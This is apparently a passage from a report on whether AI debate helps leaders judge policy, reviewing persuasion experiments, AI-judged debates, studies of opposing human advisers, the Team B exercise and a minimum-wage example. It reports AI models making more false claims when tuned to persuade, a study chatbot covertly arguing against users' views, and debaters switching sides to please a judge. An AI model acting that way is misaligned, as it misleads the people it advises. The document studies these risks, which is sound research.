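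When a debate goes against the adviser, it would make more sense for the leader to pause and investigate than to reject the advice automatically. In this example, debates go against the adviser 158 times in 1,000, and the adviser is still right in 114 of those cases, or 72%. When the debate supports the adviser, the chance that the advice is wrong falls from 5% to 0.7%. If the decision can wait, a debate used this way can be worth holding even though its verdict alone is less reliable than the adviser.

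Measuring the share of wrong advice that judges catch takes many judgments when the adviser is usually right. With a 95% accurate adviser, an experiment needs 1,000 judgments to include 50 pieces of wrong advice. If judges caught 40% of those, the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points. Experimenters therefore have a practical reason to make consultants wrong half the time, even though this makes judges more suspicious than they would be of a real adviser.

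Leaders also may not know how often their adviser is right on the questions they care about. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Whether they can do as well on conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, is still untested. Policy advice usually depends on conditional forecasts. If the adviser were right on only 70% of them, debate judges would need to be right just over 70% of the time to beat deferring to the adviser, a much easier target than 95%.

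## Opposing arguments on political questions

Experimenters can't calculate a judge's accuracy when nobody knows the right answer to the question. Those who study arguments about immigration or the minimum wage therefore measure other outcomes, such as whether people changed their minds, learned relevant facts, became more consistent or moved closer to their opponents. Their experiments show that opposing arguments can cancel out each other's influence, but not that people who hear both sides choose better policies. The same conversations can even look successful on one of these measures and unsuccessful on another.

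### Frames that cancel out

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing arguments on two issues in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Each argument was a frame, which presents an issue in terms of one consideration. The first issue was whether to let a hate group hold a rally. People are more willing to allow it if they have just read about free speech, and less willing if they have just read about public safety. The second was a plan to limit urban growth, where one frame stressed saving open space and another stressed the economic costs.

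Chong and Druckman used pretests to find out which frames people considered strong or weak. Participants in the main experiments then read different combinations of frames, and a control group read none. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to leave average opinion close to that of the control group. When participants read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one usually influenced their opinions more, even if they saw the weak one more often.

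A frame is "strong" here if the audience finds it persuasive. In a review article from the same year, *Framing Theory*, Chong and Druckman warned against confusing strong frames with intellectually or morally better arguments. A strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies, and it often persuades through symbols, endorsements or party loyalty. The safety frame may be strong because people can easily picture a riot, even in a town where the police expect no trouble.

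Truth may still give a speaker some advantage. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions with known answers and found that human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the correct answer, but AI persuaders did not. The researchers suggest that people may be bad at deliberate deception, or that AI systems may be such strong persuaders that the truth adds little. If either explanation is right, a frame's success is weaker evidence of its truth when an AI system presents it.

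Cancellation is also hard to interpret. Suppose average support for the rally is 4 on a seven-point scale, the free-speech argument alone raises it to 5, and the safety argument alone lowers it to 3. People who read both average 4. This could mean that everyone weighed the arguments and found them equally good, that everyone ignored both, or that half the readers moved up a point and half down. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested AI models on legal decisions, adds another possibility. A judge that can't evaluate arguments will find two opposing ones equally convincing, so it will wrongly seem hard to persuade.

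Hearing both frames has some value for a leader, because it reduces the influence of whichever adviser speaks first. But when the frames cancel out, people return to roughly their original opinions, which is the right outcome only if the evidence is balanced or those opinions were sound. If the evidence clearly favours one side, a good judge should move towards it.

Consistency between people's values and their policy choices can also be measured without knowing the right answer. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that people who heard opposing frames chose policies that fitted their own values better than people who heard only one frame did. This helps when a dispute is about values, but it doesn't correct factual mistakes. Someone who puts public safety first and wrongly believes that a rally will turn violent is consistent in opposing it.

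### One AI system and 707 political issues

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*), presented each person with only one side. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of an assigned position, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

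The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. For comparison, professionally made video advertisements typically move opinion on policy issues by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

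Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that political campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Knowing about the individual listener added less than one point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the benefit of asking for information varied between models, so the result may not hold for all of them.

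Hackenburg and colleagues then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. By this fairly lenient standard, 81% of claims were accurate, but most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

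| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model expects to persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

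The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, among models that the researchers had trained in the same way for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The last row of the table suggests that false claims did not drive persuasion. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no clear link to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that tries to give as many supporting facts as possible probably makes false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

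In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation, which had 5.6 checkable claims. The model also made about three times as many true claims as in an average conversation. The estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

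Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the importance of information as good news, because it means that evidence and argument move people. This is partly right, since a person who responds to facts is easier to correct than one who responds to flattery. But each participant got facts from only one side, because the model had been told which position to defend. A model defending the opposite position would have picked different facts. In the same team's companion study on elections, for example, described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and other participants talked with a chatbot that promoted the other side.

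Checking a speech's claims is a better guide to its quality than measuring changed minds, because the claims can be compared with something like an answer key. However, this scores the argument, not the opinion the listener ends up with. Every claim in a speech for rent control in a city could be true, and the policy could still be a mistake there. The study also can't show how an opponent would have affected the outcome. If two systems tuned for persuasion argued opposite sides at the same rate, a listener would hear about 44 claims, of which about 13 would be false. Exposing the other's errors would help each system persuade the listener, but each might use its time to make more claims instead.

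### Whether the effects reach a leader

Experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform built for the study. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. This had little effect because the subject rarely came up. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study had a large effect.

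This is more reassuring about the public than about leaders. Most people seldom discuss policies like basic income with a chatbot, but a head of government who uses one to think about policy does so every day.

A debate has one built-in protection because the judge knows both speakers are advocates. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of this kind of knowledge on 1,500 people, using 60 of the British policy positions from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect by about 7 points. The researchers mostly chose positions on which persuasion had worked especially well, with original effects of 10 to 21 points, so the reduction is large, but some persuasion probably remained.

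Whether less persuasion means better judgement depends on what the chatbot was arguing for. A warning makes people less responsive to an advocate who is right as well as to one who is misleading. Similarly, in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers trusted the AI adviser less in general but did not become clearly better at telling when to trust it.

### Two AI advocates and one listener

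Few researchers seem to have tested the arrangement most relevant here, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a policy issue to the same person. No large experiment of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest match is *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), a rather odd study in which six participants watched AI-generated rap battles in Japanese on 20 topics. In the battle about whether Japan should charge for ambulances, one side argued that people who think about the cost will use the service differently, and the other that the needy would suffer.

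Participants gave their opinion before and after each battle. They changed it in 63 of 120 cases (52.5%). In 38 of the 57 cases where they didn't, they had opposed the proposal at the start. The researchers took the changes as a sign that people had reconsidered and the unchanged opinions as a sign that the battles didn't push people too hard, an interpretation under which almost any result would count as a success.

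All 120 answers came from people who had watched a battle, so some of the changes may have happened only because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Nobody heard only one side either, so the experiment can't show what the second rapper contributed. Even a much larger experiment would need more than a count of changed opinions, because moving from opposing ambulance fees to supporting them is an improvement only if the fees are a good idea.

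*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a bigger project with a different aim. Its 814 participants discussed AI policy, each in a group with four AI agents that held different views. The agents had instructions to press early for specific changes, engage with other people's arguments and change their minds when the arguments warranted it. The exercise is therefore more like a committee drafting a proposal than a debate. It may expose a participant to more views than two fixed advocates would. However, a text that everyone accepts may be well reasoned, or it may just leave out the points they disagreed on.

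A useful experiment would assign people at random to hear the case for a policy, the case against it, both or neither. Researchers could then ask them about claims from the arguments that fact-checkers had found to be false. The answers would show whether hearing an opponent stops people from believing false claims, which studies where each person hears only one side can't show. They still wouldn't establish who had reached the right opinion on the policy.

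### AI debates on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions without right answers, but all the judges were AI models. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates, and GPT-5-chat compared the quality of individual arguments. The debaters were four stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most questions were moral dilemmas, and some were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

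The researchers first asked each model for its view several times, in different wordings. They dropped every question on which any model's answer depended on the wording, which left 145 of 300. Each model then argued for both the position it had favoured and the opposite one. Models won more often when they defended their own view, but GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer and more relevant.

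Carro and colleagues see the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions. It picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its decisions, whoever was arguing, and the researchers attribute this largely to its prior beliefs. If the judge and the debaters mostly agree about moral dilemmas, which seems likely for models trained in similar ways, a debater defending its own view is usually also defending the judge's.

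Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with it. The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to favour, but rarely switched without a description. A leader whose views are well known could therefore ask two AI systems for their honest positions and get the leader's own opinion from both. Assigning the systems opposing sides avoids this problem.

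The study also found that when the debaters took turns, so that the second could answer the first within each round, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. A verdict that depends on who speaks last is unreliable whatever the right answer is, so this flaw can be detected without an answer key. Anyone who uses an AI judge on a policy question can check for it by holding the debate a second time with the order reversed. Passing this check proves little, because a judge that ignores both debaters and follows its own opinion will always pass.

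### Deliberation as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI influence by the process that produced it, since people can't agree on which opinions are right. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced and carefully checked material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then survey them again. Participants often learn a measurable amount about the subject and sometimes change their opinions substantially.

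The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 people each talk with one of six AI models about one of these subjects or, in a control group, about travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively related for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but not in the control group.

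Unlike deliberation in the original polls, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. Averaged across the questions, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but stayed about the same after the conversations. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, although the growth was not significantly different from that in the control group (p = 0.07). Whether someone would approve of these chatbots therefore depends on whether they care about the direction of change or want people to agree more.

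Even a perfect match with a deliberative poll would not show that people had become more accurate, because a few hundred well-informed citizens can all move towards a policy that fails. Hewitt and colleagues defend the polls as a legitimate way to change minds, which is different from an accurate one, and they advise against training models to reproduce the results.

What people learn in a deliberative poll is closer to a measure of accuracy, because researchers can score a factual quiz, but it is only part of good judgement. A voter can learn the current tax rate, the size of the deficit and the cost of a proposed benefit without getting better at predicting how the benefit would affect employment. If one side chose the facts, voters could even score higher while forming a more one-sided picture of the issue.

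### Moderation and approval from both sides

Some researchers count bringing people's opinions closer together as a success. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect lasted a month. Less hostility between citizens may well be good for a country, but it is weak evidence about whether their opinions on the war became more accurate.

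Moderation can look like better judgement when scores are averaged across people. Suppose two people disagree about whether a package of sanctions will work, and one gives it a 90% chance and the other 10%. If it works, their Brier scores (the squared-error measure from the COVID-19 experiment, where lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. If a chatbot had talked both of them into saying 50%, each would have scored 0.25. The average would have improved, and by just as much if the sanctions had failed, though neither person had learned anything about sanctions. The forecast of the person who was right would have become much worse, so a better average doesn't show that a chatbot would improve an individual leader's judgement.

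Arguing with an AI system can soften opinions, but the effect depends on which side the system takes. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants defended their own view against an AI partner, while others had to argue against their own view as the AI partner defended it. The first group moderated their position and came to see their opponents more favourably. The second group seems to have been discouraged from rethinking, perhaps because a knowledgeable chatbot was arguing eloquently for what they already believed. The study had limited statistical power to compare these conversations with working without AI, so the contrast between the two groups is the more dependable result. A leader who wants to reconsider a policy should probably ask the AI system to attack it, though the experiment doesn't show whether the leader ought to be persuaded.

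Agreement between groups can also mean that both sides approve of the same advice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 29,736 reactions from Americans to one-sided and balanced AI answers on political issues. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or how. On 60% of issues, the balanced answer scored highest on the paper's measure of approval from both liberals and conservatives. The next most successful kind of answer scored highest on 15%.

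This test is sensible for a chatbot that serves the whole public, but it has an obvious gap for advice to a leader, because an accurate answer may anger one party and a vague one may please both. The researchers also measured how much approval a balanced answer loses among people who would have preferred one that took their side. They treat this loss as a sign of how tempted those people would be to switch to a model that agrees with them. A leader can give in to that temptation more easily than most people, by replacing the adviser.

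## Competing human advisers in laboratories and governments

Courts and governments relied on opposing advisers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In laboratory experiments, people have learned from two opposing speakers who gave reasons or risked a penalty for lying, although reasons helped much less on hard problems. Government cases are harder to study because they have no control group and often no known correct answer. The best-known official trial, the CIA's Team B exercise of 1976, is a cautionary example of how organisers choose advisers.

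### Speakers who know the answer and may lie

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) studied whether jurors can learn from opposing expert witnesses by having 324 university students answer maths questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing.

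A control group worked alone. For everyone else, the experimenters picked two participants before each question, showed them the right answer and let each report an answer to the group. One speaker gained 50 cents for every listener who was right and lost 50 cents for every listener who was wrong. The other speaker had the opposite incentives. Listeners knew about these incentives but did not know which speaker had which. The speakers were anonymous and changed between questions, so nobody could build a reputation.

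In the simplest version, a speaker could say only "a" or "b". Economic theory predicts that listeners will ignore such statements, because lying carries no penalty and they can't tell whom to trust. In other versions, speakers paid a fine for lying, or experimenters sometimes checked the statements and replaced false ones with the truth. In the version closest to an AI debate, each speaker had three chances to give reasons, either choosing them from a list of good and bad ones or writing their own. Listeners then read a transcript.

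| Condition | Change in chance of a right answer (points) | Change in earnings per question |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing speakers only | +14, not significant | +6 cents, not significant |
| Exchange of reasons, free to speakers | +44 | +13 cents |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 per reason | +43 | +15 cents |
| 50% chance of a check, no fine | +23 | +1 cent, not significant |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +46 | +19 cents |
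| $1 fine for every lie | +51 | +23 cents |
| $15 fine for every lie | +56 | +29 cents |
| Certain check, no fine | +54 | +24 cents |

All changes are relative to the control group. The accuracy column overstates how much the procedures helped, because blanks counted as wrong answers. Advice that merely encouraged people to guess would have raised their accuracy, even though guessing earns nothing on average. This may explain why the 50% check raised accuracy by 23 points but earnings by only a cent. An exchange of reasons raised earnings about half as much as a $15 fine did.

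The paper's abstract reports that competition alone improved decisions, but the overall gain could be due to chance. Listeners clearly benefited only when both speakers told the truth, which raised their chance of a right answer by 37 percentage points. Listeners seem to have assumed that two speakers with opposite interests must be right if they agree. This was a good rule, since there were only two occasions when both speakers lied. A leader can apply it to rival advisers whose interests really conflict, but not to two AI debaters that share the same bias.

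When the speakers exchanged reasons, the one who profited from right answers always told the truth and the other always lied. They therefore never agreed, so the listeners' improvement must have come from the reasons themselves. These listeners also did better than those who heard only answers, though the difference in earnings was not quite significant for free reasons (p = 0.08).

Checks made speakers more honest only when those caught lying also had to pay a fine. A $1 fine had no clearly weaker effect on honesty than a $15 fine, even though the smaller fine could still leave a liar with a profit. A speaker could earn $5.50 by misleading all 11 listeners, so lying was certain to lose money only with the $15 fine.

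The experimenters could check and fine the speakers because they had the answer key. A leader can't fine an adviser today for a false claim about what sanctions will do next year. Exchanging reasons doesn't require an answer key, so it is the most useful of these conditions for judging policy debates.

### Reasons on easy and hard problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, split the results of the same experiments by problem difficulty. They counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it.

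| Condition | Earnings on easy problems | Earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Opposing speakers only | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Exchange of reasons, free to speakers | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Certain check, no fine | 45 cents | 38 cents |

On hard problems, people who read the reasons earned no more than people who heard only "a" or "b". Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the speakers accused each other of lying. The figures are rough because the statistical model behind them predicted earnings above the 50-cent maximum in a few conditions. Still, judges in the physics debates had the same trouble with explanations they could not check. This matters for policy advice because a leader is most likely to ask for a debate on a problem that seems hard.

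The paper's further conclusion, that exchanging reasons closed the gap between participants with higher and lower SAT scores, is doubtful. The higher scorers earned 11 cents more per question than the lower scorers when speakers paid for each reason, and 12 cents more when participants heard only the opposing answers. Only the 12-cent gap was statistically significant, but the two gaps are almost the same size. The lower-scoring group also included students at the 87th percentile nationally, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who are weak at maths.

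### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Business researchers have studied two ways of building disagreement into group decisions. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced to strategic planning in 1969, a second group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides argue. An AI debate over two policies is like dialectical inquiry, and an AI that only criticizes one policy is a devil's advocate.

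Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy in 1986 with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups of business students worked on a case about a company's strategy, and raters scored the quality of their recommendations and of the assumptions behind them. Both adversarial methods scored higher than consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. This may matter to a president who needs the losing side to carry out the policy.

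Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation for the better recommendations. Groups using either adversarial method outperformed the average of their own members, and consensus groups did not. This is a modest achievement, however, since a leader who knows which adviser is best could also beat the average by asking that adviser.

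Raters' scores are also a weak substitute for known correct answers, because a recommendation that anticipates objections looks more thorough whether or not the plan would work. Other experiments avoided this problem by comparing people's predictions of a company's results with the known results. Participants made their predictions after reading an expert's analysis, sometimes with a critique attached.

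Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), which reviews 52 studies from five decades, likewise finds that experiments favour devil's advocacy. Case and field studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry, but a company that tries a method on a real decision rarely has an identical company to compare itself with. The review also notes that leadership is a factor in the field studies but not in the experiments, so the experiments don't show how a powerful person responds to a critic.

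Genuine disagreement may work better than role-played disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to test whether they mainly sought information that supported the option they already preferred. Groups whose members initially disagreed resisted this bias better than groups that used a devil's advocate, and differences in confidence helped explain why. The experiment measured what information people sought, which is only one step towards a good decision.

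This result complicates the case for assigning sides to AI debaters. Assigning sides stops two AI systems from both telling a leader what the leader wants to hear, but the leader knows that at least one is playing a role and may discount its arguments. One way to avoid this is to ask several systems the question without revealing the leader's view, then hold the debate between systems that gave different answers.

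De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. In their meta-analysis, teams that disagreed more about their work performed worse on average (a correlation of about −0.23). This may be because struggling teams have more to argue about. A larger meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn in 2012 found almost no relation. Two AI debaters will not carry resentment into the next meeting, but the officials who agree with each of them might.

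American intelligence agencies have adopted devil's advocacy, and a 2004 law requires their analysts to use structured techniques of this kind. According to RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the agencies have promoted these techniques strongly but made little effort to assess them. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) reviewed the research and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, but one in three of the 80 analysts in an accompanying survey said they never used structured techniques.

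### The case for multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents should not leave disagreement among their advisers to chance. He described how advice can go wrong even when advisers are able and well informed. They may settle their differences in private and present the president with a single recommendation. They may argue in front of the president but leave out a plausible option, or nobody may be willing to defend an unpopular one. Sometimes the only people who test a plan's assumptions are its supporters. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, for example, the CIA both planned the operation and assessed its chances.

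George's remedy was a managed competition, which he thought would work only under three conditions:

- The advocates must have comparable expertise, information, staff, bargaining skill and standing with the president.
- Someone at the presidential level must oversee the process, strengthen weak advocates and bring in new ones for neglected options. George gave this job to the national security adviser, who could not do it fairly while also promoting a policy.
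- There must be enough time for advocates to argue and respond.

I. M. Destler replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* that multiple advocacy has limits and drawbacks. Presidents have little time, and many want a national security adviser who gives advice. Officials who argue for a policy in front of the president and lose may also be reluctant to carry out the alternative. George had acknowledged some of these drawbacks, so the disagreement was partly about how often a president would find them worth accepting.

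Small costs can put people off listening. Boudreau and McCubbins describe related experiments by McCubbins and Rodriguez (2006) in which 97% of people chose to hear what others had to say when listening was free. The share fell to 50% at a small price and 4% at a larger one.

George's evidence came from historical episodes, and it is hard to know how a decision would have turned out with different advice. The conditions are still a useful checklist for an AI debate. Equal resources and enough time are easier to provide when the debaters are two copies of one model, because they have equal ability, can read the same files and can prepare their cases overnight. The debate still needs a neutral manager to choose the models, write their instructions and decide which options they will argue about.

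### The Team B exercise

In the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, complained that the CIA underestimated Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, proposed that independent experts produce a competing estimate. CIA director William Colby resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it the following year.

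Three outside panels received access to the CIA's classified material. Two studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and caused little public controversy. The third, which became known as Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The organisers set up no panel of people who thought the agencies were exaggerating the threat.

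Team B argued that the CIA had counted weapons but neglected intentions, and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. When the two sides met in November 1976, the CIA sent relatively junior analysts to face veterans of many policy disputes, and by most accounts the analysts did badly. George had warned about this kind of mismatch. The agencies' final estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, although people still disagree about how much Team B contributed to the change.

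Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check later:

- It projected that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was about 235.
- It expected no economic limits on Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976.
- It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that such a system might exist anyway. None came to light.

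The claim about Soviet intentions is harder to settle. Pipes defended it in 1986, arguing that Team B had been right to take Soviet military doctrine seriously. Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War partly supported each side. The Soviet military had planned in detail for fighting a nuclear war, but Soviet political leaders feared one and were less aggressive than many American analysts had believed.

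Most later assessments of Team B are critical. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 1978 that Team B represented only one segment of expert opinion, though some members disagreed about what to conclude from the episode. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, wrote in 2003 that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong and that its mistakes consistently exaggerated the danger. Supporters reply that the CIA needed a challenge and had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. The National Academies have since listed "team A/B work" among the structured techniques that intelligence agencies have studied.

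### Who chooses the debaters and the question

A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies had overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation in every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B wanted to raise this estimate further, so a president who split the difference between the two sides would have been further from the truth than one who heard only the CIA. Neither side thought the official estimate was too high, and the organisers had no plan to invite an adviser who did, because the exercise began with a complaint that it was too low.

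The staff who set up an AI debate could make the same mistake by asking whether the government's response to a threat is strong enough. One debater would say yes, the other would say no, and perhaps neither would argue that the threat is smaller than everyone assumes. It would be better to ask how large the threat is, and to have officials who disagree approve the wording of the question and the instructions to the debaters. If only supporters of a policy set up the debate, the leader should be as suspicious of their choice of opponent as of their arguments.

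Asking advisers for forecasts with numbers and dates also helps, though not with the decision at hand. Historians could check the Backfire projection within eight years, while Team B's view of Soviet intentions is still in dispute. If a leader records such forecasts from AI debaters and scores them later, the leader can start the next debate with some evidence about which debaters to believe.

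## One policy question taken apart

Suppose a head of government asks two AI systems to debate whether to raise the minimum wage by 20%. That question has no answer key, but it involves many smaller claims, some of which closely resemble the questions in the experiments. Whether the experiments' accuracy gains carry over depends on which of these claims determine the answer.

A real case for comparison is California, which raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains by 25% in April 2024, from $16 to $20 an hour. Economists still disagree about the effects.

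### How to check each kind of claim

The debaters would probably disagree about several kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistic | One million people earn less than the new minimum | Look it up |
| Finding of a cited study | A paper estimates a 3% fall in jobs | Read the paper |
| Forecast | Restaurants will employ fewer people in two years | Wait two years |
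| Path not taken | Without the rise, restaurants would have employed more people | Estimate it from similar places |
| Weight of an effect | One lost job matters as much as 20 pay rises | No test exists; the leader decides |
| Option nobody raised | A tax credit would help poor families more | Ask people outside the debate |

The results of the story debates should carry over best to official statistics and study findings, which the leader's staff can look up. Stocktonia (2026), a local news site in California, describes two mistakes of this kind from the fast-food dispute. One group blamed the new wage for 10,700 lost jobs but began counting almost ten months before the law took effect. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, retracted a similar report because its author had misinterpreted some data. A capable opponent could have pointed out the wrong starting date in one sentence.

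Forecasts are hard to use because even a correct one doesn't show the policy's effect. Restaurant employment can rise in a growing economy even if a higher minimum wage has eliminated some jobs. The job loss is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without the increase, which economists have to estimate from places that kept their old minimum.

These estimates depend on which places California is compared with. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in wages. The estimate was −0.19 with a conventional comparison and −0.04 with more weight on places whose trends before the law were similar to California's. Fast-food wages rose by about 7%, so the two estimates imply job losses of about 1.3% and 0.3%.

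The estimated job loss also depends on the date and the data set. In *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) used the same two official data sets as Dube. After one year, they estimated a loss of 3% in one and 1.5% in the other. After two years, the estimate was about 3.5% in both. An experimenter using the first-year results as an answer key would have had to choose between two numbers, then replace that number a year later. A loss of around 3% is about 18,000 jobs, according to Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026).

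Both sides could also quote genuine but different figures for the rise in prices. A Berkeley study reported by Fortune (2026) used data from the delivery company DoorDash and found a rise of about 1.5%. In *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a rise of 3.3 to 3.6%, but they measured restaurant food in general, including full-service restaurants that the law didn't cover. A judge who could only confirm that the quotations were genuine wouldn't learn that the studies measured different things. A debate would be useful if an opponent explained this.

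### Two forecasts and three leaders

To see what settling the facts would achieve, suppose the rise affects one million workers, and economists agree that either 20,000 or 80,000 of them will lose their jobs and that the rest will earn more. If 20,000 lose their jobs, 980,000 gain, or 49 for each job lost. If 80,000 lose their jobs, 920,000 gain, or 11.5 for each job lost.

Three leaders differ in how many gainers they require for each lost job:

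| Jobs lost | Gainers per lost job | Leader who requires 10 | Leader who requires 20 | Leader who requires 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 49 | Raise | Raise | Don't raise |
| 80,000 | 11.5 | Raise | Don't raise | Don't raise |

Only the leader who requires 20 needs to know which forecast is right. The leaders who require 10 and 60 would disagree with each other whatever the debate established. In general, a leader who requires *k* gainers per lost job will accept at most

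jobs lost = 1,000,000 / (*k* + 1)

which is about 90,900 for the leader who requires 10, 47,600 for the one who requires 20 and 16,400 for the one who requires 60. A more accurate forecast can change a leader's decision only if the plausible forecasts lie on both sides of that leader's limit.

We can roughly estimate the value of a debate for the leader who requires 20 pay rises to offset each lost job. To this leader, the policy is worth 580,000 pay rises if 20,000 people lose their jobs (980,000 − 20 × 20,000) and −680,000 if 80,000 do (920,000 − 20 × 80,000). If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is −50,000, so without further information the leader leaves the minimum wage unchanged.

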